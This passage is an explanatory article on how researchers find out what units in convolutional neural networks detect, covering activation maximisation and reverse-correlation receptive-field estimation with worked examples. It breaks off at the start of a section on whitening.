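# Activation maximisation and receptive-field estimation as ways to find out what convolutional units detect

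## What a convolutional unit computes and what it can be said to detect

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that passes an image through a stack of layers to produce an answer, such as the name of the object shown. Each layer applies small filters to the output of the layer below. The filters are learned rather than designed by hand. A training procedure adjusts them over many example images until the network gives the right answers, so the people who build it do not know in advance which edges, colours or textures its individual parts will respond to. They can read every number in the finished network, but there may be millions of them. AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, has 60 million, according to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018).

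Researchers use two families of methods to find out what a unit in a convolutional network responds to. Activation maximisation changes an image step by step to increase the unit's response, and returns the final image. Receptive-field estimation records the unit's response to each image in a large given set, and uses those responses to reconstruct the pattern or region that drives the unit. Neuroscientists were estimating the receptive fields of living nerve cells decades before deep networks existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

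### From pixels to a response

A network takes an image as an array of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. All the numbers for one colour form a channel. Writing all the image's numbers in one row gives a vector, x. For AlexNet, x has 150,528 entries (224 × 224 pixels, three channels), a figure that lecture slides from Hacettepe University reproduce from the original description of the network.

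A convolution uses the spatial arrangement of pixels, whereas multiplying them as a single row by a table of weights would treat two neighbouring pixels no differently from two at opposite corners. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes how a small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the image. At each stop, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products, usually with a constant (the bias). The distance between stops is the stride. The sums form a new grid, which is one channel of the layer's output, and a different kernel produces a different channel. *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023) reports that AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels. In later layers, a kernel has depth as well as height and width because it combines several channels of the layer below.

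A 3 × 3 kernel with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right responds positively to vertical edges with the bright side on the right. Its weighted sum is 3 over a patch that is dark (0) in the first two columns and bright (1) in the last. The sum is 0 over a uniformly bright patch, because the two outer columns cancel, and −3 over a patch that is bright only in the left column.

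Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The left-bright edge now gives 0, the same as the blank patch. For a first-layer kernel with weights w and bias b, the unit computes max(0, w·x + b), where w·x is the sum of the products. Without the ReLU, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one large convolution, and a single grid of weights would completely describe any part of the network.

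Pooling layers shrink the grids. A window slides over each channel and keeps one number at each position, either the largest value in the window (max pooling) or the mean. If an edge moves by a pixel and its peak response stays inside the same window, the output of max pooling does not change, which is why Dumoulin and Visin say pooling provides invariance to small shifts.

A *unit* is one channel of a convolutional layer, read at one position. All positions of a channel share the same weights, so they apply the same computation to different parts of the image. Shifting the image by one stride shifts the first layer's responses by one position. A researcher who understands the unit in the middle of the grid therefore also understands its copies elsewhere, except near the border, where the kernel extends past the edge of the image and the network fills the gap with zeros (padding).

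### The theoretical receptive field

A first-layer unit with a 3 × 3 kernel depends on only nine pixels. A unit in a later layer depends on more, because each of its inputs depends on a patch of pixels. The square of input pixels that can affect a unit is its *theoretical receptive field*, and its size can be calculated from the architecture without knowing the weights.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the size by working downwards from the unit. Suppose that r neighbouring positions, counted along one side, matter in a layer's output. If the layer has kernel width m and stride s, the first and last of those positions correspond to kernel placements s(r − 1) apart, and the last placement covers m positions of its own. The number of positions that matter in the layer's input is therefore

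r′ = s(r − 1) + m.

The count starts at r = 1 for the unit itself. Consider a small network with a 3 × 3 convolution of stride 1, then 2 × 2 max pooling of stride 2, then another 3 × 3 convolution of stride 1. For a unit in the last layer:

- the upper convolution gives 1 × (1 − 1) + 3 = 3;
- the pooling layer gives 2 × (3 − 1) + 2 = 6;
- the lower convolution gives 1 × (6 − 1) + 3 = 8.

The unit can depend on an 8 × 8 square, or 64 pixels of a grey image. A ReLU works on one position at a time, so it counts as a layer with m = 1 and s = 1 and doesn't change the size of the square. We can also get the width by multiplying (m − 1) for each layer by the product of the strides below it, adding up the results, and adding 1, which here gives 2 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 8. Strides affect the width a good deal because each one multiplies the contributions of all the layers above it.

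Receptive fields in real networks can be very large. Araujo and colleagues calculate that those of the final feature maps are 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, 483 in the 50-layer version of ResNet and 3,039 in Inception-ResNet-v2. The last two are wider than the images these networks normally take, so every position near the top of such a network draws partly on padding. The claim that one position stands for all the others therefore holds only roughly in those layers, and much better in the early and middle ones.

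The theoretical receptive field is also only an upper limit on the area that affects a unit. In the three-layer example, a corner pixel can reach the unit by one route through the kernels and a central pixel by nine. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that one trained network had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, but its empirical receptive field, the patch of pixels with a non-negligible effect, was only about 150 pixels wide.

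### A region or a pattern

"Receptive field" can mean a region or a pattern of weights over that region, and authors switch between the two without saying so. Bertalmío, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for the intrinsically nonlinear nature of receptive fields in vision*, define it as the extent of the visual field where light influences a neuron, and in the next sentence use it for a filter with weights. *Microsaccades, Drifts, Hopf Bundle and Neurogeometry*, a paper on early vision, calls the region the "receptive field" and the weights the "receptive profile". Barrett and colleagues use "receptive field" in a third sense, for the stimulus that drives a neuron hardest, and apply it to images made by activation maximisation. It is less confusing to keep *theoretical* and *empirical receptive field* for regions, and to use *receptive-field estimate* for any pattern or map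 reconstructed from a unit's responses to many images.

The pattern sense comes mostly from the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from 303 cells in the visual cortex of cats. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they classed 233 of these as *simple* cells. Testing a simple cell's field with small spots of light revealed adjacent excitatory and inhibitory areas, and a map of these areas usually predicted, at least qualitatively, how the cell would respond to other shapes. No such map worked for the other 70, the *complex* cells. A typical complex cell responded to a slit of light at one orientation almost anywhere in its field. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell collects the outputs of several simple cells with the same orientation and staggered positions. They called this scheme tentative,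 and Martinez and Alonso (2003) report that serious alternatives have since appeared. Fukushima's Neocognitron (1980) alternated layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells" modelled on the two types. According to Fu, these layers evolved into the convolutional and pooling layers of present networks.

For a first-layer unit, the pattern is the kernel, which can be displayed as a small picture. A deeper unit has no single pattern of this sort. One can still calculate how much its response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* uses these sensitivities as the receptive field of a nonlinear neuron. These sensitivities depend on the image, because different images leave different ReLUs at zero. A deep unit therefore has one theoretical receptive field but many local patterns, and any method that returns a single picture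 has to select among them or blend them.

### Selectivity, tuning curves and invariance

A unit is *selective* if it responds strongly to some images and weakly to most others. To measure selectivity for one property, researchers usually vary that property of the stimulus, hold the rest fixed, and plot the response as a *tuning curve*. Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells had narrow tuning curves for orientation, since turning a slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

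*Invariance* is the opposite case, in which a change to the image leaves the response nearly the same. It matters only for images that drive the unit, since a unit that never responds is invariant to everything. The same unit can be selective in one respect and invariant in another. The complex cells, for example, were as selective for orientation as the simple ones but tolerated large changes of position.

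A tuning curve also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed, and at what value. Fu repeats an old warning from Horace Barlow's work on the retina that a cell with no preferred direction of movement can look strongly direction-selective if the stimulus is off-centre in its receptive field. Experimenters can misread units in a network in the same way.

### What "detect" can mean

Someone who asks what a unit detects may want to know its *best input*, the image that produces the strongest response among all images of a permitted contrast. Activation maximisation searches for this image. The best input alone does not show how quickly the response falls as the image changes, or whether a quite different image produces a response nearly as strong.

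Another possible answer is the *average effective input*, the mean of many images, each weighted by the response it produces. Neuroscientists call this the spike-triggered average. It describes the unit's ordinary working range better than an extreme image does, but averaging can cancel out patterns the unit responds to. Fu shows this with a channel in AlexNet's second layer that combines two first-layer filters responding to opposite contrasts. The ReLUs remove negative responses before the second layer adds the two filters' outputs, so a square and its photographic negative produce almost the same output, but the square disappears when the two images are averaged.

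A unit can also be described by *all the inputs* that activate it strongly, including dissimilar ones. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) search for a batch of images at once, each of which must activate the unit strongly while differing as much as possible from the others. The differences among these images show what the unit is invariant to. A complete list is infeasible for any realistic image size, so in practice the search yields only a sample.

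The most demanding use of a description is to *predict* how strongly a unit will respond to an image nobody has tried. Running the network easily gives the answer, but researchers want a description much shorter than the network that still gets the response right. Simple cells seemed to offer one, yet Bertalmío and colleagues report that in 2005 the standard model, built on linear filters, explained at most 40% of the variance of responses in the primary visual cortex, and that fifteen years later a model with a deep network in place of the filters explained about 50%. An artificial unit has no biological noise and gives the same response to the same image every time, so any error in the prediction comes from the description.

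### Notation for the worked examples

We can check what each method returns by using very small artificial units for which we know the correct answer. Let x be an image of n grey pixels, with 0 standing for mid-grey, and let f(x) be the unit's response. Each pixel of a *white-noise* image is an independent random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We measure an image's contrast by its length, ‖x‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.

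The patterns g, h and k are fixed, have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another (g·h = g·k = h·k = 0). On a 2 × 2 patch, g could be bright on top and dark below, h bright on the left and dark on the right, and k a checkerboard, all with pixel values of ½ and −½. The number g·x measures how much of g an image x contains. If x is white noise, g·x, h·x and k·x are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the number of pixels.

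The search for a best input needs a limit on image length. Doubling the contrast of an image doubles the response of a unit such as f(x) = max(0, g·x), so without a limit the response could grow without bound. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) therefore requires ‖x‖ = ρ, where ρ is the allowed length. The best input for f is then ρg, which gives a response of ρ.

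Even this unit, about the simplest possible, responds to images that look little like g. The image ½ρg + 0.87ρh has length ρ (to rounding) and produces half the maximum response, although three-quarters of its squared length comes from h. Strong responses to noise are also rare. A white-noise image on the 8 × 8 square from the earlier example has a typical length of 8, so setting ρ = 8 makes the comparison fair. The best input then gives a response of 8, while only roughly one noise image in 30,000 gives a response of even 4.

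## Optimising an image for one unit (activation maximisation)

Activation maximisation changes the image while keeping the trained network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. Erhan and colleagues named the method in 2009, but the idea is older. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, list several earlier papers describing very similar searches on early neural networks.

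### The objective and the algorithm

Erhan and colleagues hold the image's length at ρ, so their search looks for

x* = the image that maximises f(x) among all images with ‖x‖ = ρ.

Many later papers subtract a penalty instead:

x* = the image that maximises f(x) − λR(x).

Here R(x) is a number that is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets how much it counts. The algorithm is nearly the same for both versions:

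1. Fill the image with random pixel values. Erhan and colleagues drew each one from the range 0 to 1.
2. Run the network on the image as far as the chosen unit and record the response.
3. Compute the gradient ∇f(x), which lists the response's sensitivity to every pixel. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, finds all these numbers in one backward pass from the unit to the pixels.
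4. Change the image a little in the direction of the gradient, x ← x + η∇f(x), where η is the step size. Then rescale the image to length ρ, or subtract a multiple of the penalty's gradient.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the response hardly rises any more.

Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the average length of the training images, and found that one step size worked for all the units in a layer. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) mention two simpler stopping rules: stopping when the unit reaches a target response, or after a fixed number of steps.

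### A unit with a known answer

The unit r = max(0, g·x) shows how the algorithm behaves when it works. Wherever g·x is positive, the gradient is g, so each step adds a multiple of g to the image and rescaling shrinks everything else. With ρ = 8, a step size of 8 and a starting image with g·x = 1, the response rises from 1 to 6 after one step, then to 7.5 and 7.9, approaching 8. The image approaches the known best input, ρg, which is the kernel at a different contrast. Likewise, the optimised image for any first-layer unit with weights w is ρw/‖w‖. If a penalty of λ‖x‖² replaces the fixed length, the optimised image is g/(2λ), which has the same pattern, with its contrast set by λ.

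The search can fail even for this unit. If g·x is negative for the starting image, the ReLU's output and gradient are both 0, so the image never changes. This happens for half of all white-noise images. Erhan and colleagues avoid the problem by maximising the unit's weighted sum before the nonlinearity, and the examples below do the same.

### Local maxima and the starting image

A deeper unit's gradient changes with the image because the image determines which ReLUs output zero and which values max pooling selects. The response can therefore have many local maxima, and which one gradient ascent climbs towards depends on the starting image.

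Suppose a unit applies the same kernel at two places that do not overlap and outputs the larger response. If g is the kernel at the first place and h is the kernel at the second, then f(x) = max(g·x, h·x). The gradient is g if the starting noise contains more of g than of h, and h otherwise. The search therefore ends at ρg or ρh, and a single run finds only one of them. If the second place counts for slightly less, so that f(x) = max(g·x, 0.9 h·x), half of all white-noise starts still end at ρh. The response there is only 0.9ρ, but no small change to the image improves it.

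Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts for each unit. On handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images, most starts gave roughly the same pattern and nearly the same response, contrary to what they had expected. With 20 × 20 patches, the search no longer settled on a single maximum. They used deep belief networks and stacked autoencoders, which learn from images without labels, rather than convolutional networks.

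Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starting images often lead to similar results in convolutional networks too. This is weaker evidence for a single activation peak than it seems, because deep units respond similarly to all noise images. Multifaceted visualisation instead starts from averages of different groups of training images, which can lead to different results for the same unit.

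### One position or a whole channel

The researcher also has to choose whether to maximise a channel's response at one position or the sum or mean of its responses at all positions. If the objective is the response at one position, every pixel outside the theoretical receptive field has a gradient of exactly zero and keeps its starting value unless a penalty changes it. The resulting image shows where the pattern lies and how large it is. If the objective covers the whole channel, every position contributes to the score, so repeating the pattern across the image raises it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made most of the images in *Feature Visualization* with the channel objective.

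Readers can easily mistake the repetition for a property of the unit. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) optimised images to activate channels in three convolutional networks (MobileNet, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3). In MobileNet they saw striped, edge-like patterns in the early layers, honeycombs and spirals in the middle layers, and textures resembling fur and eyes near the top. They suggest that the repeated tiling in the middle and deep layers may contribute to invariance to pose and scale. But the channel objective would produce tiling even for a unit with no such invariance, so the images alone can't support that interpretation.

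### Why the search produces fine patterns

Without a penalty on unnatural images, optimising an image for a deep unit usually produces fine, high-contrast texture that people cannot recognise, although the unit responds to it very strongly. Patterns like this, in which brightness changes from one pixel to the next, are usually called "high frequency".

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) offers a tentative hypothesis for why the gradient contains too much fine structure. Natural images contain much more coarse structure than fine structure. In the first layer of the paper's networks, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average response of 90, about 17 times the average of 5.4 for the five with the highest. A second-layer unit that combines both kinds of filter would need larger weights on the fine ones to compensate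 for their weaker responses. The gradient passes back through the same weights, which amplify its fine structure.

A small example shows how large the effect could be. Let g be a smooth pattern and k a checkerboard, let the unit compute f(x) = g·x + 3k·x, and suppose that natural images typically contain 17 times as much g as k. On natural images, the smooth pattern then contributes 17 for every 3 from the checkerboard, so anyone observing the unit's responses would call it a detector of g. But among inputs of fixed length ρ, the one that maximises f is ρ(g + 3k)/√10, and the checkerboard accounts for nine-tenths of its squared length. The algorithm maximises f correctly, but its objective doesn't account for which images the unit normally receives.

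The architecture also contributes. Olah and colleagues write that strided convolutions and pooling create checkerboards in the gradient. For instance, a kernel of width 3 with a stride of 2 covers every second pixel along a row twice and the others once, so neighbouring pixels receive gradients of different sizes. They add that nobody fully understands why these patterns form.

### Penalties and blur

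The simplest remedy is a length penalty. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) was perhaps the first paper to apply activation maximisation to the large convolutional networks that followed AlexNet. It used this penalty to get faintly recognisable images for the output units. In practice, applying the penalty means multiplying the image by a number slightly below 1 at every step. This keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating, but it cannot remove fine texture. In the example above, the optimal image becomes (g + 3k)/(2λ), which is still nine-tenths checkerboard.

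Yosinski and colleagues suppress the texture directly by blurring the image slightly every few steps, so a fine pattern survives only if the gradient rebuilds it faster than the blur removes it. A total variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, has a similar effect. On a 2 × 2 patch with values of ½ and −½, a checkerboard has four neighbouring pairs that differ by 1, for a total of 4, while a patch that is bright on top and dark below has a total of 2. Both methods also weaken real edges and fine texture, so a smooth optimised image may mean that the unit prefers smooth patterns or that the blur removed the detail. A bilateral filter, which smooths within regions but not across strong edges, reduces this damage.

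Yosinski and colleagues also set pixels to zero if their values were small or they contributed little to the response, which leaves an object on an empty background. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked, by eye, four that gave images people could recognise. Because they selected for recognisability, we can learn little about the units from the fact that the images are recognisable. The best single combination used a very weak length penalty and a blur every four steps, with no pixels set to zero.

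### Random shifts

Another remedy, which Mahendran and Vedaldi credit to Google's 2015 "inceptionism" work, is to shift the image by a random amount before each step. The image must then produce a strong response on average over many shifts. This favours coarse shapes, which hardly change when moved by one pixel, over fine checkerboards, which turn into their own negatives. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that random shifts gave larger and crisper structures for AlexNet's tree frog output unit.

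Olah and colleagues extended the idea to small changes in size and angle. At each step they moved the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels.

These transformations change the optimised image even for a linear unit. Averaging g·x over many shifts of the image gives the same result as applying g averaged over the opposite shifts. The optimised image is therefore a blurred copy of the kernel, and the stripes of a finely striped kernel may cancel almost completely. The channel objective mostly avoids this, because a shifted image produces much the same responses at other positions. When optimising a single position, the shifts need to be small compared with the details of interest. Random rotation similarly makes it harder to tell how precisely a unit prefers one orientation.

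### Fourier parametrisation and MACO

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. The algorithm can store the strength and position of each wave (the Fourier coefficients) instead of pixel values. It then computes the image from the coefficients and passes the gradient back to them. Olah and colleagues scale the coefficients so that every frequency has equal energy in natural images. They treat colour in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of real pixels tend to rise and fall together.

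The scaling makes the search slow to add fine detail. In the example with g and 3k, storing the amount of k in units 17 times smaller makes the checkerboard part grow 17² = 289 times more slowly. The scaling does not change which image is best if the objective stays the same. With a length penalty on the pixels, the final image is still nine-tenths checkerboard, but a researcher who stops early sees mostly g. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps and were unsure whether the scaling only speeds up the search or also steers it to different maxima. In their experience, the response kept rising slowly with more steps, so the number of steps is a hidden choice that affects the image.

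The Fourier approach fails on newer, deeper networks, according to Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Fine texture eventually dominates whatever transformations one adds. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and optimises only the phases, which determine where the crests of each wave fall. If r is the fixed set of magnitudes, φ the phases and F⁻¹ the step from waves back to pixels, the image is

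x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)),

and the search changes φ alone. They chose phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO runs for 256 steps and needs only two transformations, random crops and a little added noise.

We can work out what MACO would return for the linear unit, leaving the crops and noise aside. The response g·x is, up to a constant, a sum over all waves of

|G|·r·cos(φ − γ),

where |G| and γ are the magnitude and phase of that wave in the kernel. Each term is largest when φ = γ. The optimised image therefore has the kernel's phases and the magnitudes of an average photograph. A kernel made of narrow stripes of a single width comes back with broad structure that it does not contain, and waves that are absent from the kernel keep their random starting phases. MACO can thus show how a pattern is arranged but says very little about which frequencies the unit prefers. Fel and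 colleagues accept a version of this point: an informative image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

They also measured how much the restrictions lowered the response. On FlexiViT, a transformer rather than a convolutional network, MACO images for output units reached an average response of 5.1. Without the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the average rose to 11.7, but the images looked less like real ones. For the Fourier method, dropping the transformations raised the response from 3.2 to 12.4. An image made with all the restrictions is therefore the best the search found among images of a permitted kind, not the input that activates the unit most.

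### Generator networks and search without gradients

A stronger restriction is to generate the image with a second network. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator, G, that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. It was trained to reconstruct realistic images from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The search maximises f(G(c)) − λR(c) over the code c, with the gradient passing back through both networks. The results have natural colours and whole objects, whereas pixel-based searches for "bell pepper" tend to scatter pieces of pepper across the image.

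The unit may respond only to shiny green skin, and the generator may add the rest of the pepper because such skin appears on peppers in its training photographs. Olah et al. and Fel et al. both raise this objection, which seems decisive if the goal is to learn what one unit detects. A researcher could address this objection in a particular case by removing parts of the generated object and measuring the unit's response again.

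Generators also make it possible to search without gradients. Neuroscientists cannot backpropagate through a living brain, so Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, used a genetic algorithm. It generates 20 images from 20 codes, records the unit's response to each, and combines and alters the codes, favouring those with the highest responses, to make the next 20. After 500 rounds, or 10,000 images, one CaffeNet output unit reached a response of 72.4, compared with 40.6 for the best of about 1.4 million ImageNet images. Across seven networks, the optimised image produced a higher response than the best ImageNet image for the vast majority of units they tested.

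Each trial in the genetic search returns a single number, while a gradient gives one number per pixel, so the number of values to be searched matters far more than in gradient ascent. Xiao and Kreiman found that searching over raw pixels worked as well as using a generator for units in CaffeNet's second convolutional layer, but worked poorly in most of the deeper layers they tried. Starting from the 20 ImageNet images that activated a unit most, instead of the 20 that activated it least, made no difference in the second layer but led to somewhat higher final responses in later ones. Gradient ascent is the natural choice for an artificial network whose weights are known. The genetic search is interesting mainly because researchers can use it to run the same experiment on artificial units and living cells.

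### Methods of 2025 and 2026

The older recipes are still in everyday use. *SALVE* (2025) combines a length penalty, total variation and random transformations. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimises Fourier coefficients and penalises pixel values to encourage dark backgrounds, so the dark backgrounds in its images are not evidence about the network. Both papers apply activation maximisation to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's responses with a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise groups of units.

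Some newer methods no longer maximise the response. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) first collects real image patches that drive the unit strongly, then adjusts a new image until its responses in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the real patches. It compares the two distributions by sorting both lists of responses and taking the squared differences between entries of the same rank. It also weights each response by its estimated relevance to the chosen unit, so that grass behind a bird does not count towards a unit for beaks. An image with the same motif repeated everywhere fits badly, because real patches rarely produce so many high responses at once.

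For output units of ResNet50, a separate classifier identified the intended class in 67% of the VITAL images, 13% of the MACO images and 69% of real photographs. ResNet50 itself recognised only 29% of the MACO images, although MACO had maximised the output for the intended class. This can happen because an image that activates one unit may activate a similar unit even more. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two antelopes, the hartebeest and the impala. However, Fel and colleagues had reported that six other networks recognised between 82% and 97% of their MACO images for ResNetV2. The two papers used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes, and each tested its own method against a rival's, so the figures don't show conclusively how good MACO is. VITAL's images are more realistic partly because it starts from real images of the right kind, so they summarise natural patches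 and are not an independent check on them.

*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) replaces the step-by-step search with a model, Vis-Lens, that learns a space of image codes organised by the responses of network units or brain regions. Moving a code in the right direction produces a realistic preferred image at once. Zhao and Wang report stronger responses and more realism than with a recent competing method. The old doubt about generators also applies to Vis-Lens, because a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, helps to draw the image.

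In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) question whether a single best image is the right goal. They instead draw many images from a distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(βf(x)), where p(x) is the probability of image x in nature, f(x) is the response to it, and β sets how strongly the response counts. Of all distributions with the same average response, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images. Activation maximisation with a penalty on unrealistic images finds only the most probable image in this distribution. They used a diffusion model for p(x) and tested the method on features of the vision model DINOv3 rather than on single convolutional units.

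The peak can look very different from the samples. If p(x) is white noise on an 8 × 8 square, f(x) = g·x and β = 4, the samples are ordinary noise images with 4g added to each. Nearly all of them have a length of about 9 and look like noise. The peak is 4g without noise, and has a length of 4.

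## Averaging noise images by the unit's response (reverse correlation)

Unlike activation maximisation, which builds an image to suit one unit, reverse correlation starts from images made without regard to any unit. The researcher shows the network a large set of random patterns, records the unit's response to each, and uses these responses to estimate the pattern that drives the unit. Neuroscientists developed the method for living cells, and *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, by Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, reviews its use on cells from the retina to the visual cortex. Researchers measure a nerve cell's response by counting its spikes, the electrical pulses it fires, while for a network unit they record its output.

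### The response-weighted average

The images are usually white noise. If xᵢ is the i-th image and rᵢ is the response to it, the response-weighted average is

a = Σ rᵢxᵢ / Σ rᵢ.

Images that produce no response add nothing to the sum, and those that produce a strong response count most. An image that drives the unit tends to contain some of the unit's preferred pattern, along with a lot of unrelated noise. The noise differs from image to image, so it cancels in the sum and leaves the pattern.

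The unit r = max(0, g·x) shows this exactly. Under white noise, g·x is a normal random number with mean 0 and variance 1, so the mean response is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The mean of r times g·x is ½, because (g·x)² has a mean of 1 and r is zero in the half of cases where g·x is negative. The average a therefore has a component of 0.5/0.40 = 1.25 along g. It has none along h or k, because h·x and k·x are independent of the response. So a ≈ 1.25g, which has the same direction as the kernel. Activation maximisation gave ρg for the same unit, so the two results differ only in contrast.

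Reverse correlation and activation maximisation also give the same pattern, up to scale, for the unit that weighted a checkerboard k three times as heavily as a smooth pattern g. If a ReLU follows the sum g·x + 3k·x, that pattern is g + 3k. White noise contains as much fine structure as coarse, so the response-weighted average reflects the unit's weights rather than the mixture of patterns in photographs.

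With a finite number of images, some of the unrelated noise remains. For r = max(0, g·x) on n pixels, the leftover noise after N images is about √(2(n − 1)/N) times as long as the true pattern. On an 8 × 8 square, the average's correlation with g is about 0.94 after 1,000 images and 0.99 after 10,000. Schwartz and colleagues give the same rule for nerve cells, with an error that grows as the square root of the ratio of pixels to spikes. They report that a good description in the primary visual cortex typically took at least 100 spikes per dimension, which would mean 6,400 spikes for our 64 pixels. This figure doesn't carry over directly to networks, because a noiseless, graded response is more informative than a single spike.

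Shared weights also make noise samples easier to collect from a convolutional network than from a nerve cell, because one large noise image supplies a separate patch for every position away from the border. Neighbouring patches overlap, so they are not fully independent samples, but they require almost no extra computation.

### The response-weighted covariance

A single average merges patterns if the unit responds to several. Consider a second-layer unit that adds two first-layer outputs, r = max(0, g·x) + max(0, h·x). Its average is 0.63(g + h), a blend of the two kernels. The response-weighted covariance keeps more of the information:

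S = Σ rᵢ(xᵢ − a)(xᵢ − a)ᵀ / Σ rᵢ.

S is a table with one row and one column per pixel, and each entry measures how two pixels vary together among the weighted images. Its eigenvectors are patterns at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted images along its pattern. White noise has a variance of 1 along every pattern, and weighting by the response leaves that variance at 1 if the pattern has no effect on the unit. An eigenvalue clearly above or below 1 therefore indicates that the pattern affects the unit.

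For the two-kernel unit, the eigenvalues are 1.5 for (g − h)/√2, 0.71 for (g + h)/√2 and 1 for everything else. The analysis correctly shows that two patterns matter, but neither eigenvector is one of the kernels. Schwartz and colleagues stress that the eigenvectors and the average together identify the set of all mixtures of the true filters, and that many different pairs of filters would produce the same set. To find g and h themselves, the researcher has to plot the response against the amounts of the two recovered patterns and look at its shape.

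The size of an eigenvalue also doesn't show by itself whether a pattern excites or suppresses the unit. The single-kernel unit r = max(0, g·x) has just one unusual eigenvalue, 0.43 for g. It is low even though g raises the response, because the images that drive the unit cluster around 1.25g. Schwartz and colleagues remove the average's pattern from every image before they compute the covariance, and then read high eigenvalues as excitatory and low ones as suppressive, though they call even this labelling crude.

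It makes sense to compute both the average and the covariance, because each can miss a pattern that the other finds. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, give the example of an exponential response, such as r = exp(g·x). Weighting the noise images by this response shifts their distribution by g without changing its spread, so every eigenvalue of the covariance stays at 1, but the average still finds g. An "energy" unit responds equally to a pattern and its negative, so its average vanishes, but the covariance can still find the pattern. In a simulation of such a unit in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), the average had a correlation of 0.061 with the true filter, while the leading covariance pattern had a correlation of 0.989.

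In practice, the irrelevant eigenvalues scatter around 1 because the sample is finite. To tell relevant eigenvalues from this scatter, Schwartz and colleagues shift the recorded spikes in time relative to the images, which breaks any real connection between them, and recompute the largest and smallest eigenvalues 1,000 times. If an eigenvalue from the unshifted data falls outside the 95% range of the recomputed ones, they accept its pattern, remove that pattern from the images and test the remaining eigenvalues again. For a network, shuffling the responses among the images would serve the same purpose.

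The size of the covariance table is a problem for large images. AlexNet has 150,528 input values, so its table would have almost 23 billion entries. The method therefore suits units with small theoretical receptive fields.

### Which images the method allows

If a unit's response depends only on g·x, the response-weighted average of the images points along g, provided that the average is not zero and the images come from a *spherically symmetric* distribution, in which all images of the same length are equally likely. Samengo and Gollisch prove this with mirror images. Each image is the sum of a part along g and a remainder perpendicular to g. Reversing the sign of the remainder gives a mirror image of the same length, so the two images are equally likely. They also have the same part along g, so they produce the same response. Their remainders therefore cancel in the average, leaving only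 the part along g.

White noise from a normal distribution satisfies the condition, but many other kinds of random image do not. Suppose each image has one pixel set to +1 or −1 and the others at 0, and a two-pixel unit has the kernel (0.8, 0.6). With a plain ReLU, the unit responds with 0.8 when the first pixel is +1 and 0.6 when the second is, so the average points in the same direction as the kernel. Adding a bias of −0.5 before the ReLU reduces these responses to 0.3 and 0.1, and the average then gives the first pixel three times the weight of the second. With a bias of −0.7, the second pixel gets no weight. More data would not correct the error, because it comes from the choice of images.

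The plain ReLU is an exception because max(0, u) equals half of u plus half of |u|. If every image is as likely as its negative, the |u| part cancels in the average, and the unit behaves on average like a linear unit. Schwartz and colleagues note the same exception for uniformly distributed noise. Few units in a trained network meet this exception, because most have a bias and deeper units are not a single ReLU applied to one kernel.

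The covariance has a stricter requirement, because the irrelevant eigenvalues are sure to equal 1 only for normally distributed noise. Samengo and Gollisch show that for other spherically symmetric images, these eigenvalues still share a single value, which was about 0.8 in one of their examples. The researcher can then look for eigenvalues that differ from this value instead of from 1, if there are enough irrelevant patterns to identify it.

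### Whitening and its failure on photographs

If the pixels are correlated, the average is distorted even for a very simple unit. Whitening corrects for the correlations by multiplying the average by the inverse of the images' own covariance:

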